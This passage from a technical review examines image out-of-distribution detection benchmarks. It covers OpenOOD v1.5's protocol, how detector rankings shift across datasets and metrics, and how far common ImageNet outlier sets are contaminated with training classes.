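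The table lists the four standard benchmarks in version 1.5. Two more, for full-spectrum detection, use the same outliers as the ImageNet rows.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Default classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | ResNet-18, three runs |
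| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | ResNet-18, three runs |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | ResNet-18, three runs |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | ResNet-50, one network |

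**Dividing the ID images.** Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the test images for validation and test on the other 9,000. For ImageNet-1K, they leave the 1.2 million training images untouched so that anyone can evaluate an existing classifier. They use 5,000 of the 50,000 official validation images for tuning and the other 45,000 for testing. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset for researchers with less computing power. Because it shares its outliers with ImageNet-1K, comparing results on the two should show how the number of classes affects a detector, although the change from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network complicates this.

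To build the outlier sets for the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed CIFAR classes. They left out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet altogether. Each near-OOD group also includes one set from the same source as the ID images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, and SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the collection that ImageNet-1K came from. A detector can't do well on these sets by picking up traces of a different camera or resizing method. However, SSB-hard's classes were chosen by label, so an image may still show a training class that its label omits.

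To choose training outliers for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR, which left the 597 classes of TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K has no training outliers, because outliers that share no class with the test sets are hard to find.

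Training outliers can resemble test outliers even when the two sets share no classes. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, about seven points above the best post-hoc detector. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between the training outliers, TIN-597, and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. Both consist of ImageNet photographs. On the far-OOD sets, which look quite different from TIN-597, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, below several methods trained without outliers.

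OpenOOD tunes a post-hoc detector's adjustable settings by trying every value in a fixed list. For each value, it computes the AUROC between the ID and outlier validation images, then uses the value with the highest AUROC on the test sets. For KNN, this means choosing $K$ once per benchmark, not once per outlier set. With settings chosen this way, ODIN scored below MSP on the near-OOD sets of all four benchmarks.

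The validation outliers share no classes with the test outliers, but in each benchmark they share a source with one of the test sets. On CIFAR, that set is Tiny ImageNet, in the near-OOD group. On ImageNet, it is OpenImage-O, in the far-OOD group. The search therefore favours settings for hard outliers on CIFAR and for easy ones on ImageNet. ODIN's best settings varied with the type of outlier, so this difference could affect how tunable detectors compare with MSP. Zhang and colleagues do not report results with other validation outliers.

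The automatic search is also off by default in the released code, according to OpenOOD's project notes. Unless researchers turn it on, detectors run with the default settings, so a paper that reports "OpenOOD results" needs to state whether it used the default settings or the search.

For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 three times, each for 100 passes through the data with the standard classification loss. All post-hoc detectors then use the same three networks, so an unusually good network helps every detector. For ImageNet-1K, they use a ready-made ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of image models. For methods that change the training, they use the inventors' published networks where possible. Otherwise, they fine-tune the torchvision network for 30 more passes, which may understate how well a method would perform if it were used from the start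 of training.

OpenOOD's main measure is AUROC, which it calculates for each outlier set and then averages within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. On ImageNet-1K, NINCO's 5,879 images therefore count as much as SSB-hard's 49,000, so each NINCO image has about eight times the weight of an SSB-hard image. If the images were pooled, SSB-hard would make up 89% of them.

Some methods were unstable across the three runs. OpenGAN's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 54.6% with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so its results ranged from useless to respectable. MSP's near-OOD result on ImageNet-200, by contrast, varied by only 0.06 points. The ImageNet-1K results have no error bars, so it is unclear whether temperature scaling's small near-OOD lead over MSP there (77.1% against 76.0%) would survive retraining.

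### Gaps in the protocol

OpenOOD separates near-OOD from far-OOD on ImageNet by measured difficulty, yet Zhang and colleagues criticise a rival benchmark by Galil and colleagues (2023) for a similar practice. Galil and colleagues sort ImageNet-21K images into difficulty levels for each combination of classifier and detector, so MSP and ASH are tested on different images at the same level. OpenOOD has the advantage of testing every detector on the same images. But its groups still reflect what was difficult for the detectors available in 2023, and a detector with different weaknesses might do better on SSB-hard than on Textures. The v1.5 paper gives results for each outlier set in an online table, which is safer to use than the group averages when two detectors have different strengths.

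OpenOOD also leaves out detectors based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images and flag inputs that are improbable under it. Zhang and colleagues exclude them because they have not worked at the scale of ImageNet and are generally less competitive. They would also need their own network designs and training procedures. These reasons are practical, and OpenOOD's results cannot confirm that generative detectors are weaker. Three of the included training methods (CSI, VOS and NPOS) also lack ImageNet-1K scores because training them exceeded the available computing power.

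AUROC does not measure how much time or memory a detector uses. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that some, including KNN and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer than the fastest. KNN and the Mahalanobis detector also need feature vectors from the training images, which takes memory. Two detectors with the same AUROC may therefore differ greatly in how practical they are to run in a camera or a car.

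The benchmark covers only image classification. To test whether the framework extends further, Zhang and colleagues gave textures and scenes as outliers to a network that estimates a person's age from a face. MSP reached an AUROC of 58.4% on textures but 39.7% on scenes, which is worse than chance. The energy score showed the reverse pattern, with 45.3% on textures and 63.7% on scenes. The researchers treat the results as strong evidence that OpenOOD applies to other tasks, because some detector beat chance on each set. The experiment establishes that the code runs on a regression problem, but nobody could have chosen the right detector without knowing the outliers in advance, and even the best one separated faces from textures poorly.

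The leaderboard accepts results that authors produce themselves. In May 2024, a GitHub user asked the project to list a new post-hoc detector (rmagesh148, 2024, *CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard*). Jingyang Zhang, who maintains the leaderboard, asked for an easy-to-integrate results file and said that adding the detector's code to the library was optional. Because the results came from version 1 of the benchmark, he asked for a rerun on version 1.5, including the CIFAR tests, which had also changed slightly. A co-author then asked which constants OpenOOD uses to normalise images, since these can change a network's outputs.

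Zhang's check caught an outdated benchmark, but a results file does not show how the submitters chose their settings or whether they tried several networks and kept the best. If a method changes the training, its entry also depends on the submitter's own network. Comparisons between post-hoc detectors are safer if the submitters use the networks that OpenOOD distributes.

### PyTorch-OOD

PyTorch-OOD, a library for the neural network framework PyTorch, is the closest counterpart to OpenOOD. Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier (2022) describe it as a way to speed up research and make experiments easier to reproduce and compare. It supplies detectors, training losses, datasets and trained models as separate parts that researchers can combine. OpenOOD is more prescriptive because it specifies which outliers to use with each classifier.

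Zhang and colleagues make three criticisms of PyTorch-OOD:

- It had 19 methods in May 2023, against 40 in OpenOOD. The package description in PyTorch-OOD's *A Library for Out-of-Distribution Detection with PyTorch* lists ten detectors and nine training losses, which gives the same total.
- It included faulty outlier sets, namely the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images and a set called ImageNet-O. The creators of ImageNet-O selected images that fooled a ResNet-50 with MSP as the detector, so the set is biased against that combination.
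- Its tests rewarded detectors for flagging covariate-shifted images of known classes, such as the drawings in ImageNet-R.

The criticism of the resized sets is sound. The objection to ImageNet-O is also reasonable, but version 1 of OpenOOD used the same 2,000 images in its ImageNet benchmark. Whether a detector should flag a drawing of a known class depends on the purpose of the test. PyTorch-OOD's package description does list ImageNet-R among its "outlier variants", which conflicts with the definition of OOD as a new class.

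PyTorch-OOD's developers have since added OpenOOD's tests to the library, which answers part of the criticism. According to PyTorch-OOD's *Benchmarks*, the library now replicates the version 1.5 benchmarks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its CIFAR-100 benchmark still uses the outlier sets from version 1, with a warning that images overlapping with CIFAR-100 are not removed. Yang and colleagues had removed 2,502 such images from Tiny ImageNet, so the two libraries can give different scores for the same detector on a benchmark both call OpenOOD. PyTorch-OOD also offers the original ODIN benchmark, with the resized sets and without a warning. The ODIN benchmark is useful for checking old results but a poor choice for testing new detectors.

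### The project since 2023

Version 1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, three years after it came out, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatically generated copy of the project's GitHub page. Zhang and colleagues had planned a version 2 covering object detection, image segmentation and language tasks. The project page contains an invitation to help build it, but the maintainers have hidden the text. The latest news item is from November 2024, when the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* accepted the version 1.5 paper. Zhang and colleagues last revised the paper the next month.

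The code has kept changing under the same version number. By June 2026, GitPedia listed more than 60 methods, including post-hoc detectors that are not in the version 1.5 paper, such as SCALE, fDBD and NCI. ImageNet-1K had also gained a fourth set of covariate-shifted images, ImageNet-ES, which was not on OpenOOD's project page in May 2024. The label "OpenOOD v1.5" is not specific enough to reproduce a result, so a paper should also identify the exact state of the code used.

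The leaderboards seem less active than the code. All six are hosted on OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). In January 2026, the page's only news item was still the June 2023 launch, and it still described the project as covering 40 methods. The request to list CombOOD shows that authors were submitting results in 2024, but individual entries are undated.

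Zhang and colleagues mention that version 1.5 fixed implementation bugs and refer readers to an online change log. They do not specify in the paper which detectors the bugs affected, so readers cannot tell from it which version 1 scores were wrong. In February 2024, a user opened an issue about the newer code, questioning the number of layers in the Mahalanobis ensemble, which combines several layers of the network. The issue was still on OpenOOD's list that May. It is not a confirmed bug, but the detector performs below chance, with a near-OOD AUROC of 46.3% on CIFAR-100 and 49.7% on ImageNet-1K. Its strong results in 2018 relied on layer weights fitted to the test outliers, and losing that advantage may explain the poor results without any error in the code.

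The survey of test settings does not cover papers from 2025 and 2026, so the share of recent work that follows the protocol is unknown. By March 2026, Scopus had counted 150 citations of the version 1 paper by Yang and colleagues, but a paper can cite OpenOOD without using its datasets or its tuning procedure. Some recent papers do use the benchmark, including *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tests a detector that collects likely outliers as it runs and uses them to judge later images. The detector's scores depend on the images that came before, and OpenOOD's fixed test sets do not control for this unless researchers also agree on the order and mix of the images.

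## Whether rankings hold from one dataset to another

OpenOOD tests every detector on the same images and classifiers, yet the top-ranked detectors still change with the ID dataset. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar et al., 2021) had already reported this for MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector.

### Three detectors on sixteen dataset pairs

Tajwar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID sets. The outliers came from the same three datasets and from CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (photographs in nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10), and the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from the ODIN paper. They dropped two pairs because the classes overlapped, which left 16.

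For each ID set, they trained a ResNet-34 three times and averaged the results. No detector could be tuned on outliers, so ODIN used a temperature of 1000 and no input perturbation, and the Mahalanobis detector used one layer and no input noise. The table gives AUROC in %, first with all the training images and then with 10% of them.

| ID set | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | MSP, 10% | ODIN, 10% | Mahalanobis, 10% |
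|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.0 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
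| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| SVHN | STL-10 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
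| SVHN | CelebA | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 94.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.1 |

With all the training images, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector each beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and the Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN on 12. The margins vary widely, from at most 1.2 points between any two of the three detectors with SVHN as ID to the Mahalanobis detector's 8.4-point lead over ODIN on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Despite its 14 wins, ODIN's mean AUROC over all pairs is only slightly higher than MSP's (88.5% against 88.4%), because its two losses are larger than most of its wins. The Mahalanobis detector averages 89.9%.

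The Mahalanobis detector performed worse than MSP when the ID set was CIFAR-100 and the outliers were CIFAR-10 or STL-10, which show similar everyday objects. Similarity alone doesn't explain this, because the Mahalanobis detector ranked first when CIFAR-10 was the ID set and CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers.

Six of the pairs use the resized images with the speckle described earlier. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on all six of these pairs but on only six of the other ten, so some of its lead may come from the speckled images.

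### Why the geometry of the data matters

Tajwar and colleagues built two small datasets of points in a plane to show that neither MSP nor the distance from a test point to the nearest training point can be the best outlier score on every dataset. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly, so they differ only in how well they detect outliers.

In the first dataset, one class clusters around the point (−10, −10), the other around (−2, −2), and the outliers around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier puts its boundary roughly halfway between the two classes, near (−6, −6). MSP rises with distance from this boundary. With two classes and a logit gap of $z$,

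$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If the logit gap equals the distance along one axis, an average ID point has $z = 4$ and a score of 0.98, while an average outlier has $z = 12.5$ and a score above 0.99999. MSP gives every outlier a higher score than every ID point, so its AUROC is 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100% because the outliers are far from all the training points.

In the second dataset, the first class consists of nine points on a ring and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The second class is a ring of 15 points further off, and the ten outliers cluster around the origin, between the stray points and the second ring. The outliers are closer to the boundary than the ID points, so MSP gets 100%. The distance score gets 32.5% because the outliers are about 1.1 units from the stray points, and a held-out ID point can easily be further than that from any training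 point. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.0 to 1.7 units apart, and half of all ID points are held out for testing.

The result in the second example depends on how the distance score is defined. Tajwar and colleagues also averaged the distances to all the training points in each class and took the smallest average. This version gets 100%, because a few stray points hardly affect an average. So nearest-neighbour distance fails on this arrangement, but not every distance-based detector does. On image data, the same averaging rule, which they call POD, beat the Mahalanobis detector on only four of the 16 pairs.

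In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for the same dependence in trained networks. They measured how tightly each network's features cluster around the class means and how closely those means line up with the classifier's weights. The 22 detectors they tested tended to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the network and training method. These correlations do not establish that geometry causes the rankings, and the researchers suggest testing this by training networks with controlled amounts of clustering.

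### Fewer training images

ODIN beat the Mahalanobis detector on four of the 16 pairs with all the training images, and on 13 with 10% of them. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which needs a lot of data to estimate. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries when there are 512 features, the usual size of a ResNet-34's last layer before the logits, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images.

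Classifier accuracy also fell, from 96% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 79% to 37% on CIFAR-100. The detectors used features from these less accurate classifiers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad covariance estimate from that of bad features.

The Mahalanobis detector was still far ahead when SVHN was the outlier set, at 82.3% against 52.8% for ODIN on CIFAR-100. These large wins nearly offset its many losses, so its mean AUROC over the 16 pairs is 77.6%, against 77.8% for ODIN. It also lost to MSP on nine pairs, so MSP ranks above it by number of wins but below it by mean AUROC, at 77.2%.

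Tuning the detectors on test outliers did not remove the reversal. Tuned ODIN beat the tuned Mahalanobis detector on five pairs with all the training data and on ten pairs with a tenth of it.

### Rankings on CIFAR and ImageNet

The rankings of 20 post-hoc detectors also change from one dataset to another in the OpenOOD results of Zhang and colleagues. KNN has the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 (90.64%) but ranks 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K (71.10%). ASH ranks 16th of 20 on CIFAR-10 (75.27%) but first on ImageNet-1K (78.17%). The table gives each detector's near-OOD AUROC in % and its rank among the 19 with scores on all three benchmarks.

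| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6 (1st) | 81.6 (9th) | 71.1 (15th) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 (2nd) | 82.6 (4th) | 77.0 (4th) |
| ViM | 88.7 (3rd) | 78.7 (14th) | 72.1 (14th) |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1 (4th) | 83.7 (1st) | 77.1 (3rd) |
| MSP | 88.0 (5th) | 83.3 (2nd) | 76.0 (7th) |
| Energy | 87.6 (7th) | 82.5 (5th) | 75.9 (8th) |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 (8th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 76.5 (6th) |
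| ReAct | 87.1 (9th) | 81.9 (7th) | 77.4 (2nd) |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 (10th) | 61.9 (17th) | 55.4 (17th) |
| ASH | 75.3 (16th) | 82.4 (6th) | 78.2 (1st) |

Spearman's rank correlation condenses the agreement between two rankings into one number. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two places and $n$ is the number of detectors, then without ties

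$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, KNN drops 14 places and ASH rises 15, which adds 196 and 225 to the sum of squared rank differences. The sum over all 19 detectors is 824, so $\rho = 1 - 4944/6840 = 0.28$. Two random orderings of 19 detectors would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in four.

KNN and ASH account for half of the sum, and without them the correlation rises to 0.55. But most of the remaining agreement comes from detectors that are weak on both datasets, such as the Mahalanobis ensemble and the Gram matrix detector. Among the nine best detectors on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.47. Nine is a small sample, and choosing detectors by their CIFAR-10 score tends to lower the correlation. Even so, the order of these nine on CIFAR-10 would not have helped a researcher choose among them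 for ImageNet-1K.

The network also changes in this comparison, from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50. ImageNet-200 also uses a ResNet-18, and its correlation with CIFAR-10 is 0.53, so the ranking changes even with the same type of network. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which use the same outliers, correlate at 0.83.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a single winner partly to inconsistent evaluation of current methods. Inconsistent tests in the original papers can't directly explain ranking reversals within OpenOOD, but they could contribute indirectly if researchers designed their detectors around the datasets they tested on.

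Results can also conflict between studies that use the same ID dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Tajwar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector beat MSP by three points. In OpenOOD, where the near-OOD group for CIFAR-10 combines CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet, MSP leads by almost four points. The studies also differ in network depth and training length.

### Averages over outlier sets

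When detectors are ranked by their average score over a few outlier sets, the ranking can depend on one of those sets. In the full-data results of Tajwar and colleagues for CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector has the highest mean AUROC of the three detectors, 82.3% against 81.5% for ODIN. Without SVHN, ODIN has the highest mean, 81.5% against 80.9% for Mahalanobis.

*RankOOD* (2025) lists OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results for each outlier set. On the four far-OOD sets, ODIN averages 79.3% and MSP 77.8%. ODIN's lead comes from MNIST, where it is almost eight points ahead. On the other three sets, MSP averages 78.3% and ODIN 77.8%. A researcher who considers handwritten digits irrelevant to an application would therefore choose MSP over ODIN.

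The Mahalanobis ensemble is an extreme case. Its far-OOD average is 66.0%, but it scores 98.2% on the digits in MNIST and only 42.3% on the scenes in Places365, which is worse than chance.

### AUROC against FPR95

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking on the same images. Tajwar and colleagues also report FPR95 with OOD as the positive class (the share of ID images flagged when 95% of outliers are caught). With full training data, ODIN beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs by AUROC but on only six by this FPR95, with MSP ahead on eight and two tied. The Mahalanobis detector kept its lead over both on either measure.

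The gap between two detectors can also look much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is 3.0 points higher than MSP's, and its FPR95 is 29.1 points lower (39.8% against 68.9%).

Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that anyone who deploys a detector must choose a single threshold and use it for every kind of outlier. Only the ID-positive version of FPR95 meets this requirement.

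The ranking of two methods can change with the outlier dataset, as in a CIFAR-10 comparison of ODIN and SNGP, a network with a distance-preserving feature extractor and an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of LSUN and 50.9% of SVHN, while SNGP accepted 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0%. ODIN was therefore better on Tiny ImageNet but worse on LSUN and much worse on SVHN. The networks also differ, so the comparison gives little evidence about the two scores on their own.

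Another of their objections is that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores lie. A detector that gives all ID images scores just below 0.50 and all outliers scores just above it has an AUROC of 100%, but a slight shift in the scores would ruin it. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1 that are high for outliers. It averages the areas under two curves, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, each plotted against the threshold. The first area equals the mean ID score $\bar s_{\text{ID}}$ and the second equals one minus the mean outlier score $\bar s_{\text{OOD}}$, so

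$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \bar s_{\text{ID}} - \bar s_{\text{OOD}}\right) .$$

A lower AUTC is better, and it depends only on the gap between the mean scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. This makes it a poor basis for ranking detectors, because squaring every score would change the AUTC but none of the decisions the detector can make. Many scores, such as energy, also have no fixed range, so the AUTC would depend on how researchers rescaled them. On Tiny ImageNet, AUTC favours SNGP over ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%), although SNGP lets through more than three times as many outliers at the standard threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge the sensitivity to rescaling and recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC.

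The choice of measure seems to matter less when a study compares more detectors and uses a statistical test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used five training runs for each combination of network type and training method, and identified the detectors that were statistically tied with the best one in each case. Their main measure, AUGRC, summarises the risk of failures among accepted predictions as the detector accepts more inputs. In 83% of 48 cases, the best detector by AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95. The FPR95 groups averaged 4.1 detectors and the AUGRC groups 2.5, so FPR95 mostly produced more ties.

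### Differences between training runs

Training noise cannot explain the largest reversals. On CIFAR-10, KNN leads ASH by 15 points in the results of Zhang and colleagues, with standard deviations over three runs of 0.2 and 1.0 points. Noise does matter in the middle of the table, where temperature scaling, MSP, OpenMax (an early open-set method), energy, maximum logit and ReAct rank fourth to ninth, all within one point of each other, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.61. Because the detectors were run on the same three networks, they should be compared network by network, but that can't be done from the published means and standard deviations.

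On the single ImageNet-1K network, places two to eight are within 1.5 points, so a different network could plausibly reorder all seven.

Tajwar and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 50 to 500 epochs, with three runs at each length, and tested detection on SVHN. Classification accuracy kept rising with longer training, but detection AUROC seemed to fall after 200 epochs. AUROC also varied much more between runs than accuracy did. Comparing detectors from separately trained networks therefore takes more runs than comparing classifiers.

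### Whether averages still identify better detectors

A detector can perform best on average without performing best on every dataset, so ranking reversals on single datasets don't rule out real progress. The question is how many datasets the average must include before the ranking can be trusted.

In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (August 2026), Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues measured how stable rankings are in anomaly detection generally, but did not study image classifiers. They ran seven fast algorithms, including a nearest-neighbour method, on 690 datasets from a benchmark for tabular data. They varied one choice at a time (the datasets, the evaluation measure, the algorithms' settings or the random seed) and drew 100 random variants of each. They defined rank instability as the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across the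 variants, averaged over the seven algorithms.

Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the benchmark variants. For any competitive algorithm, drawing at most eight variants at random was enough to find one in which it won. The choice of datasets and settings influenced the rankings most, the choice of measure had less effect, and the random seed had almost none. Selecting variants did little for the two weak algorithms, since one came first in only one of the 1,016 variants and the other in none.

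The typical instability was about 0.34 ranks. Average ranks ranged from 3.37 for the best algorithm to 4.88 for the worst, with an average gap of about 0.25 between neighbours. Averaging over many datasets can therefore distinguish the best algorithm from the worst, but the average gap between neighbours is smaller than the instability. With about 200 datasets, the instability fell to 0.2, and Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least that many.

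OOD detection benchmarks for images use far fewer datasets. OpenOOD's near-OOD score for each ID dataset averages two outlier sets, and Tajwar and colleagues used 16 dataset pairs from three ID sets. The figure of 200 may not apply to images, because image collections differ from each other in different ways than tabular datasets do. Training noise is likely to matter more for deep networks than for the simple algorithms in this study.

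Over the three OpenOOD benchmarks in the table above, temperature scaling has the best mean rank (2.7), followed by relative Mahalanobis distance (3.3) and MSP (4.7). ASH averages 7.7 and KNN 8.3. ImageNet counts twice in this average, and without ImageNet-200 the first two detectors swap places. Temperature scaling leads MSP by only 0.1, 0.4 and 1.1 points. The most consistent detectors are close to the baseline, while those with the largest gains on one dataset do worse on another.

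A detector's rank can also change when results are averaged over other conditions. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) ranks the Gram matrix detector second, with a mean rank of 6.5 over 56 training variants of one classifier, while OpenOOD ranks it 16th of 19 on ImageNet-1K. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best zero-shot detector, which needs no training on the ID classes, also changes with the ID dataset.

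An alternative to averaging is to choose a detector for each classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predicted a shortlist of about eight of their 22 detectors from the geometry of a network's features, without using any outliers. They trained the predictor on one type of convolutional network and tested it on another. They measured regret, the extra AUGRC compared with the best detector for that case, and averaged it separately for near, middle and far outliers.

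| Choice of detector | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM, the best fixed choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The regret of a shortlist is the regret of its best detector, which a user could not identify without outliers. This measure favours any shortlist over a single detector, and a random shortlist already achieves more than half of the improvement in each column. The prediction improves on that, but on 47 ImageNet models it did no better than a random shortlist. Also, three of the six outlier collections, iSUN and the cropped and resized versions of LSUN, come from the 2017 group.

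## The audit of ImageNet outlier sets

Averaging over several outlier sets helps only if the images in them are outliers, and many images in the sets used with ImageNet-1K are not. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 400 random images from each commonly used set and checked them by eye for objects from any of the 1,000 training classes. In three of the sets, more than half of the images contained such an object.

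### How many outliers show a training class

The table lists the sets from most to least contaminated. The inspectors' count excludes unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Outlier set | Contents | Share showing a training class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 9,822 photographs from 50 scene classes | 59.5% |
| Species | 700,000 photographs of 1,316 species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 1,000 classes far from the training classes | 53.4% |
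| SSB-hard | 1,000 classes close to the training classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 50,000 images from 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 15,000 images from ImageNet's 2010 contest classes that the 2012 contest dropped | 26.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 ImageNet-21K images chosen to fool a classifier | 20.2% |
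| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 images that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the margin of error is about five percentage points for shares near one half, so the true share of contaminated images is roughly 55% to 64% in Places and 37% to 46% in SSB-hard. Only OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist plants are close to clean.

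These shares apply only when ImageNet-1K is the ID set. A photograph of a beach is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but ImageNet-1K has a seashore class. ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes cover a large part of what people photograph, so almost any general image collection will overlap with them.

### How training classes get into the sets

Categorical contamination occurs when a class in the outlier set means the same as a training class or is a special case of one. For example, Places has the class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay". Cornfield similarly overlaps with corn, and lagoon with seashore and lakeshore. Most pictures in the underwater class show a coral reef or a scuba diver, and both are training classes. Huang and Li picked the 50 Places classes in 2021 because they believed that ImageNet-1K did not contain them.

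Incidental contamination occurs when a photograph from a legitimate outlier class also shows an object from a training class. A picture labelled "sky" may have a plane in it, a table knife often lies next to a plate, and many of the "striped" images in Textures show a zebra. Comparing class names does not reveal these cases. After an earlier team removed four Textures patterns that match training classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled), the contaminated share fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

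Comparing names is also an unreliable way to detect categorical contamination, especially in sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. Both ImageNet collections take their classes from WordNet, a tree with general terms above specific ones. ImageNet-21K includes terms at every level, so one of its classes can be the parent or child of an ImageNet-1K class. Researchers can remove parents and children automatically, but some overlaps do not follow the tree. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its images show German shepherds. "Alley cat" overlaps with the cat breeds in the same way. Other pairs that were missed are pickle and cucumber, king vulture and vulture, and organ pipe and organ.

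Choosing outlier classes that are far from the training classes in WordNet does not prevent contamination either. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) sorts its classes by this distance, and SSB-easy, the more distant half, has a higher contamination rate than the nearer half.

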